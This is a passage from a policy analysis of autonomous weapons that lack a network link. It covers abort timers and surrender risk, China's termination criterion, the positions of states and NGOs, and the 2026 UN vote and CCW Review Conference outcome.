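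Even with a link, the crew have to learn of the surrender before they can call off the attack. If a patrol reports it and the abort order arrives two minutes after the flag went up, the soldiers are at risk for those two minutes. With a ten-minute timer instead of a link, they are at risk for five minutes. With neither a link nor a timer, they are at risk for 55 minutes.

| What can end the attack | Time at risk after the surrender | Chance of a strike on the surrendered column |
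|---|---|---|
| Link, with an abort after two minutes | 2 minutes | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Ten-minute timer | 5 minutes | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% |
| Neither | 55 minutes | 1 − 0.9⁵⁵ = over 99% |

The rates are invented, but the ranking depends mostly on the times and can change with them. If the patrol's report takes six minutes to reach the crew, for example, the timer ends the attack first. A munition with both a timer and a link would be safer than one with either alone, because the timer still works when the link fails. If jamming blocks the abort order on 70 per cent of flights, the chance of a strike is 0.7 × 41 + 0.3 × 19, or about 34 per cent.

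A timer can therefore partly replace a link, because it limits how long an out-of-date judgement can keep causing harm. It also stops a lost weapon from endangering people the following week, as timers on mines do. But it cannot respond to new information, so it runs out at ten minutes whether the column has surrendered, is still firing, or has driven into a crowd of refugees.

A shorter timer makes the weapon safer only by making it less useful. A three-minute timer would have ended this attack before the surrender, but at the same rate, the munition would have had only a 27 per cent chance of hitting the column, compared with 65 per cent over ten minutes against a column that keeps fighting.

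In the same debate on the Irish proposal, Finland suggested another substitute: a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation, according to the UN transcript. Software might be trained to break off when it detects a white flag or a gun barrel pointing at the sky. That would help if the soldiers knew the right signal and the camera could capture it. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, but a pilot was watching and could interpret an improvised gesture. Software would have to recognise gestures its developers did not anticipate, sometimes through smoke or at dusk, and it would fail most often when people were surrendering in a hurry.

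The ICRC cites the problem of surrender as one reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine their use in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also mentions possible violations of the ban on "no quarter", which forbids ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors. Like an artillery salvo, a single launch at a fighting column hardly amounts to such an order. Sending hundreds of munitions to hunt soldiers for days, knowing that none can recognise a surrender, comes much closer.

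The crew's own liability depends on what they knew. If the column had given no sign of surrendering before the launch, they probably broke no rule by failing to stop a munition they could not reach. If the column's commander had already radioed an offer to surrender, launching a weapon that nobody could stop would be very hard to defend, even if it had a timer.

### China's criterion of impossible termination

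China defines an unacceptable weapon partly by the inability to terminate it. China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks lists five characteristics of such weapons: enough lethal force, no human intervention during the entire task, no way to terminate them once started, indiscriminate effect, and the ability to learn and expand their functions beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

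Whether a timer satisfies this criterion depends on who or what must end the operation. If the criterion means only that the operation must have an end, a ten-minute timer is enough, but so is a three-day timer or an empty fuel tank. Almost every flying weapon would then pass, and the criterion would exclude little beyond mines that stay live for years. If it means that a person must be able to stop the weapon after it has started, a timer fails, because nobody can stop the weapon early if the column surrenders in the fifth minute.

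The second meaning fits the words "once started" better, and the description of acceptable weapons supports it. A munition with a timer and no link cannot be acceptable in China's sense, since people cannot suspend it at any time. It is probably not unacceptable either, because the paper presents the five characteristics as a set, and a munition that cannot be stopped but tells tanks from buses and does not learn in flight would not have all five. China's definition leaves most unnetworked weapons in neither class, so states would have to decide separately what to do about them.

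China's remark about small weapons that deactivate once disconnected suggests that it attaches some importance to automatic shutdown. But a munition that never had a link cannot shut down in response to losing one. Its designers would have to use a timer that starts at launch, just as the one-hour limit for a drifting mine starts when the crew releases it.

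## What states, the Red Cross and campaigners say

China, unusually, defines autonomous weapons partly by the impossibility of stopping them. Most governments and campaign groups argue about human control in general and rarely mention network links, so their views on unnetworked weapons can usually only be inferred. They might think a missing link eases concerns about autonomous weapons, makes those concerns worse, or matters less than how people use the weapon.

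Hardly anyone takes the first view. Supporters value unnetworked weapons because enemies have no link to jam, but this military advantage does not address concerns about civilians or responsibility.

| Who | What a missing link does | How clearly they have said so |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Matters less than how people use the weapon | Outright, in its 2022 defence policy |
| Türkiye | Matters less than how people use the weapon | Almost outright, in Geneva |
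| United States | Matters less than how people use the weapon | Inferred from its directive, which requires no link |
| Russia | Matters only as much as each state decides | Inferred |
| Israel, India | Probably matters less than how people use the weapon | Inferred from their reliance on existing law |
| Ukraine | Probably matters less than how people use the weapon | Inferred, from little evidence |
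| China | Makes concerns worse, for a narrow class of weapons | Partly outright |
| Austria, Brazil, Pakistan | Probably makes concerns worse | Inferred from their demands for human control |
| ICRC, Human Rights Watch | Makes concerns worse | Partly outright |
| Stop Killer Robots | Probably makes concerns worse | Inferred |
| Article 36 | Matters less than limits on place and time | Inferred |

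### States that rely on existing law

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts either real-time supervision or limits set beforehand as human involvement, so a munition with no receiver can comply. Britain took a consistent position in Geneva, where it objected to a test based on the exact moment of engagement.

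The United States has taken no explicit position on network links. It told the UN in a 2024 submission that international humanitarian law already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations for autonomous weapons. It wanted states to spell out how those rules apply, and had proposed draft articles with several allies to do this. At the March 2026 session, its delegates again rejected fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

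In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it immediately without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Ease of revision is a good reason to prefer a non-binding document for detailed rules on testing software, which may be out of date within a few years. It is a weaker reason in the case of a rule against autonomous attacks on people, because new software would not make that rule obsolete.

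Russia's position is the most permissive. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it accepted that human control is important but said that each state should decide what form the control takes. It listed limits on targets, time and area, as well as prompt intervention and deactivation. A government free to choose from this list can leave out intervention and build a munition that nobody can contact. If each state sets its own standard, other states also have little basis for saying that it has failed to meet one. Russia considers existing law sufficient and argues that machines can reduce mistakes caused by an operator's fatigue or emotions.

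Türkiye also rejects a requirement for constant direct control, but in its September statement it required the weapon to stay within mission parameters authorised by a person. This would allow unnetworked weapons, but not one that widens its own search area. Türkiye mainly wanted to avoid duties beyond those it had already accepted.

Israel argued at earlier Geneva meetings that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons might comply with it better than soldiers do. It also has a commercial interest, because a requirement for a live link could rule out the fire-and-forget Harpy, which an Israeli company exports.

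India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It considers a binding instrument premature and wants to keep the discussion in the CCW, where the main military powers take part. It has also warned against widening the technological gap between states. A requirement for links that withstand jamming could widen that gap, since rich countries can more easily afford satellites and relay aircraft, but India does not seem to have made this argument.

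### China and Ukraine

China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. She calls this a carefully cultivated ambiguity. China's own criteria for unacceptable weapons exclude most unnetworked ones, so it can support a ban in principle and still develop them.

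Ukraine has reason to want strict rules because Russian drones attack its civilians. It also has reason to want freedom to use autonomy, because its forces rely on software that completes an attack after jamming breaks the link. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one at the Review Conference. Ukraine's requests in the drafting debates are compatible with unnetworked weapons, but they are weak evidence of a settled position.

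### Supporters of a treaty

Austria, Brazil and Pakistan all want binding rules, for somewhat different reasons. Austria worries that governments will later treat a weak text as final. In September 2025 it warned that adopting a low-quality definition just to reach consensus could "damage the discussions on this topic for decades or even centuries". The US delegation replied that states needed both quality and consensus and that the Group could achieve them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A narrow definition might leave some unnetworked weapons outside the rules.

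Brazil's main complaint is that diplomacy is too slow. It led a joint paper (United Nations, 2025) that already called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" for fulfilling the Group's mandate. Excélsior reported that in September 2026 Brazil called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did so for the African countries. Brazil's ambassador later said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

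Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before the Geneva talks began. It has long argued that states may go to war more readily if they do not have to risk their own soldiers. Unnetworked weapons could add to this risk, since they need neither a pilot nor a control station within radio range. Pakistan also demands that people be able to act on their judgement as well as exercise care, which suggests that it would object to many such weapons.

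A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily require a network link. Most proposed treaties would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. States could write a binding treaty that permits unnetworked weapons within strict limits on place and time, or a non-binding document that recommends a link for every weapon. The dispute over whether the rules should be binding has taken up so much of the talks that the separate question of whether weapons should have a link tends to be overlooked.

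### The Red Cross's two additional rules

In 2021, the ICRC asked for rules to ensure effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. Interpreted strictly, such rules would exclude any weapon that people cannot communicate with after launch. The ICRC's August 2026 proposals focus on targets and do not address network links.

The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that "one or more persons" trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The ICRC is concerned about the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, and also fears that police and other security forces would adopt such weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and a machine that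 reacts to a human shape could hardly judge whether those conditions are met.

The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature, while a school becomes one by use if soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave. The December 2025 draft still contained this restriction, but the Chair had removed it by July.

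| Unnetworked weapon | Ban on targeting people | Restriction to objectives by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching for military radars | Permits it | Permits it |
| Munition searching for tanks for three days | Permits it | Permits it, though a limit on duration might not |
| Munition searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over | Permits it | Prohibits it |
| Drone searching a street for people with rifles | Prohibits it | Prohibits it |

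These rules make sense for weapons without a link because a tank remains a military objective for much longer than a requisitioned truck, so the launch crew's judgement is more likely to still be correct when the weapon strikes. The rules would not protect people standing beside a radar or a tank crew who surrender after launch. The ICRC therefore also wants limits on time, place and scale, and a separate ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

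The second rule would constrain armies considerably. In Ukraine, soldiers often travel in ordinary cars and on motorcycles, which an autonomous munition could not seek out and attack under this rule. An army could still attack them if a pilot chose the particular car, since the elements exclude at least some attacks in which a person has chosen the specific target. The rule would thus encourage armies to rely on the homing software they already use rather than on software that selects targets.

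### What campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. Whether the second ban would cover a weapon without a network link depends on the definition of control. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch listed the ability to intervene after activation as one component of control, along with predictability, time to deliberate, and limits on duration and area. Operators cannot intervene after activating a weapon without a link, but the other components could still be present.

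Article 36 places more emphasis on whether users understand the system and can limit where and how long it operates. Under that approach, the ten-minute search for a warship's radar could be acceptable, but the three-day patrol of a rural road probably would not be. Like Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 would ban the drone that looks for people carrying rifles, however short its flight.

Four days before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued that armies were already testing and deploying these weapons and that rules would be harder to introduce once their use became normal military practice. They also warned of biased algorithms and weaker accountability. They said a few governments had exploited the consensus rule to block progress and that only a deadline could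 change that.

### Could autonomous weapons reduce civilian harm?

Opponents of new restrictions reply that rules against autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States made this case in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. It said that automation can help crews detect civilians and estimate the effects of an attack, and that software can guide a weapon more accurately. It also mentioned mechanisms that destroy or deactivate munitions that miss their targets. To identify a target, a machine can take risks that no commander would ask of a soldier, since losing the machine costs only money. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has similarly argued that robots need not fire first to protect themselves and do not kill out of fear or revenge.

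Russian pilots deliberately attack civilians in southern Ukraine, which gives this argument some support. An operator could not make a munition chase a cyclist if its software recognised only tanks.

But the officers who tolerate those attacks could also load a profile that targets people. A restricted machine prevents deliberate abuse only if its owners want it to or someone else can enforce the restriction.

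Critics also object to comparing autonomous weapons with unguided ones. A guided munition may well cause less harm than a barrage of unguided shells, but much of the benefit comes from its sensors and steering, which an army can keep while letting a person choose the target. To show that full autonomy protects civilians, a supporter has to compare two equally accurate weapons, one with a person choosing the target and one without. Either could turn out to harm fewer civilians, depending on how many of the software's errors the person catches.

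A munition can land within a metre of its aim point and still hit the wrong target, for example if it has mistaken a milk lorry for a rocket launcher. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch says in Excélsior that people put up with technical mistakes in daily life, but that on a battlefield a mistake can be a matter of life or death. Human soldiers make fatal mistakes too, so her remark doesn't prove that machines do worse, but it is a reason to demand evidence about error rates.

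The total harm also depends on how often armies attack. In an invented example, a new weapon halves average civilian deaths from 0.4 to 0.2 per strike. If it is so cheap and safe for its crew that an army makes 250 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 40 to 50. If the army makes fewer than 200 strikes, or if the new strikes replace more destructive ones, deaths fall. Nobody has published wartime data that would show whether such weapons raise or lower total civilian deaths.

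The humanitarian case provides little support for cutting the network link itself, because better sensors, careful identification and self-destruction all work in linked weapons. The exception is when jamming leaves only a choice between an accurate unnetworked munition and inaccurate artillery. Over open country with known military vehicles, the munition might be much better for civilians, and the ICRC's proposed rules would often permit it.

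### The General Assembly vote of October 2026

Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, approved a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

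This was a committee vote, although several news reports describe it as a vote of the UN General Assembly. The full Assembly normally votes on such texts later in the year. The resolution went further than the previous year's, resolution 80/57, in which the General Assembly had asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

A vote of 163 to 5 overstates support for a treaty. The resolution concerned "an instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be binding, and voting for it committed governments to little. Fewer states made more specific commitments. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. By November, news organisations were reporting about 100 in favour of binding rules. That is still a large group, but four of the five states that voted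 against the resolution (all except North Korea) are parties to the CCW, and any one of the four could block a decision in Geneva.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, and so blocked the adoption of an agenda. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the discussions behind closed doors, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia wanted to prevent the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. Campaigners suspected that Russia also wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons there.

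The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, as 日本時事新聞 found in the final document. On Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Negotiators continued through Friday night and reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, so the headline was premature.

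The parties had to reconcile several competing proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the Group to draft a protocol within a year. In their joint paper, they argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating rather than repeat the same discussions first. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also urged the parties to pursue a binding instrument. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures.

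| Proposal | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft in a conference paper | A draft protocol | 2028 meeting of the parties | 15 days a year |
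| Decision of the Conference | An instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, the Group must write by consensus an instrument that sets out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The Group will also examine whether states need to codify or develop the law further. Its report in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

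The decision does not contain the word "negotiate", according to 日本時事新聞, but ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations. Delegates will presumably bargain over the text whatever they call the process. However, leaving the word out let the United States and Russia accept the decision without promising a treaty, and either can still block a recommendation for one.

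The new mandate is a modest advance. From 2023 to 2026 the Group could only collect elements, and now it has to turn them into an instrument. It has 20 meeting days over two years to do this, while the seven states wanted 25 days for 2027 alone.

The Conference also endorsed the 2026 elements, and the Japanese report gives a few details of their final wording. Systems fall outside the characterization if the people behind an attack determine both the specific target and the timing. The characterization therefore probably covers a munition that waits a long time before striking a target someone chose for it, although this depends largely on how accurately "timing" translates the official text. The elements also ask states to make deactivation or neutralisation possible as far as feasible. A state could argue that a receiver is not feasible on a small munition or under heavy jamming, so the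 clause does not rule out unnetworked weapons.

According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained in a paper for the Conference that the Group had agreed only on general principles of international humanitarian law and not on specific prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was missing from the final elements, as was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Group can reconsider both bans when it meets from 1 to 5 March 2027, but the governments that objected to them can do so again.

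#### How participants judged the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She was unhappy that the procedural dispute had kept the parties from reviewing how states were implementing the Convention. Thöni thought the compromise showed that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a deeply divided world.

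The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". According to ABC Color, it considered the matter more urgent after a year in which AI systems had shown they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

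Fihn's criticism is fair on binding rules, since the parties put off that decision until at least 2028. Treaty supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single government could block such a treaty, and it might include the ICRC's prohibitions in full. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. A CCW protocol also binds only the parties that accept it. In May 2026, 111 of the 128 parties to the Convention had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers, which no army had yet used in war when states banned them in 1995.
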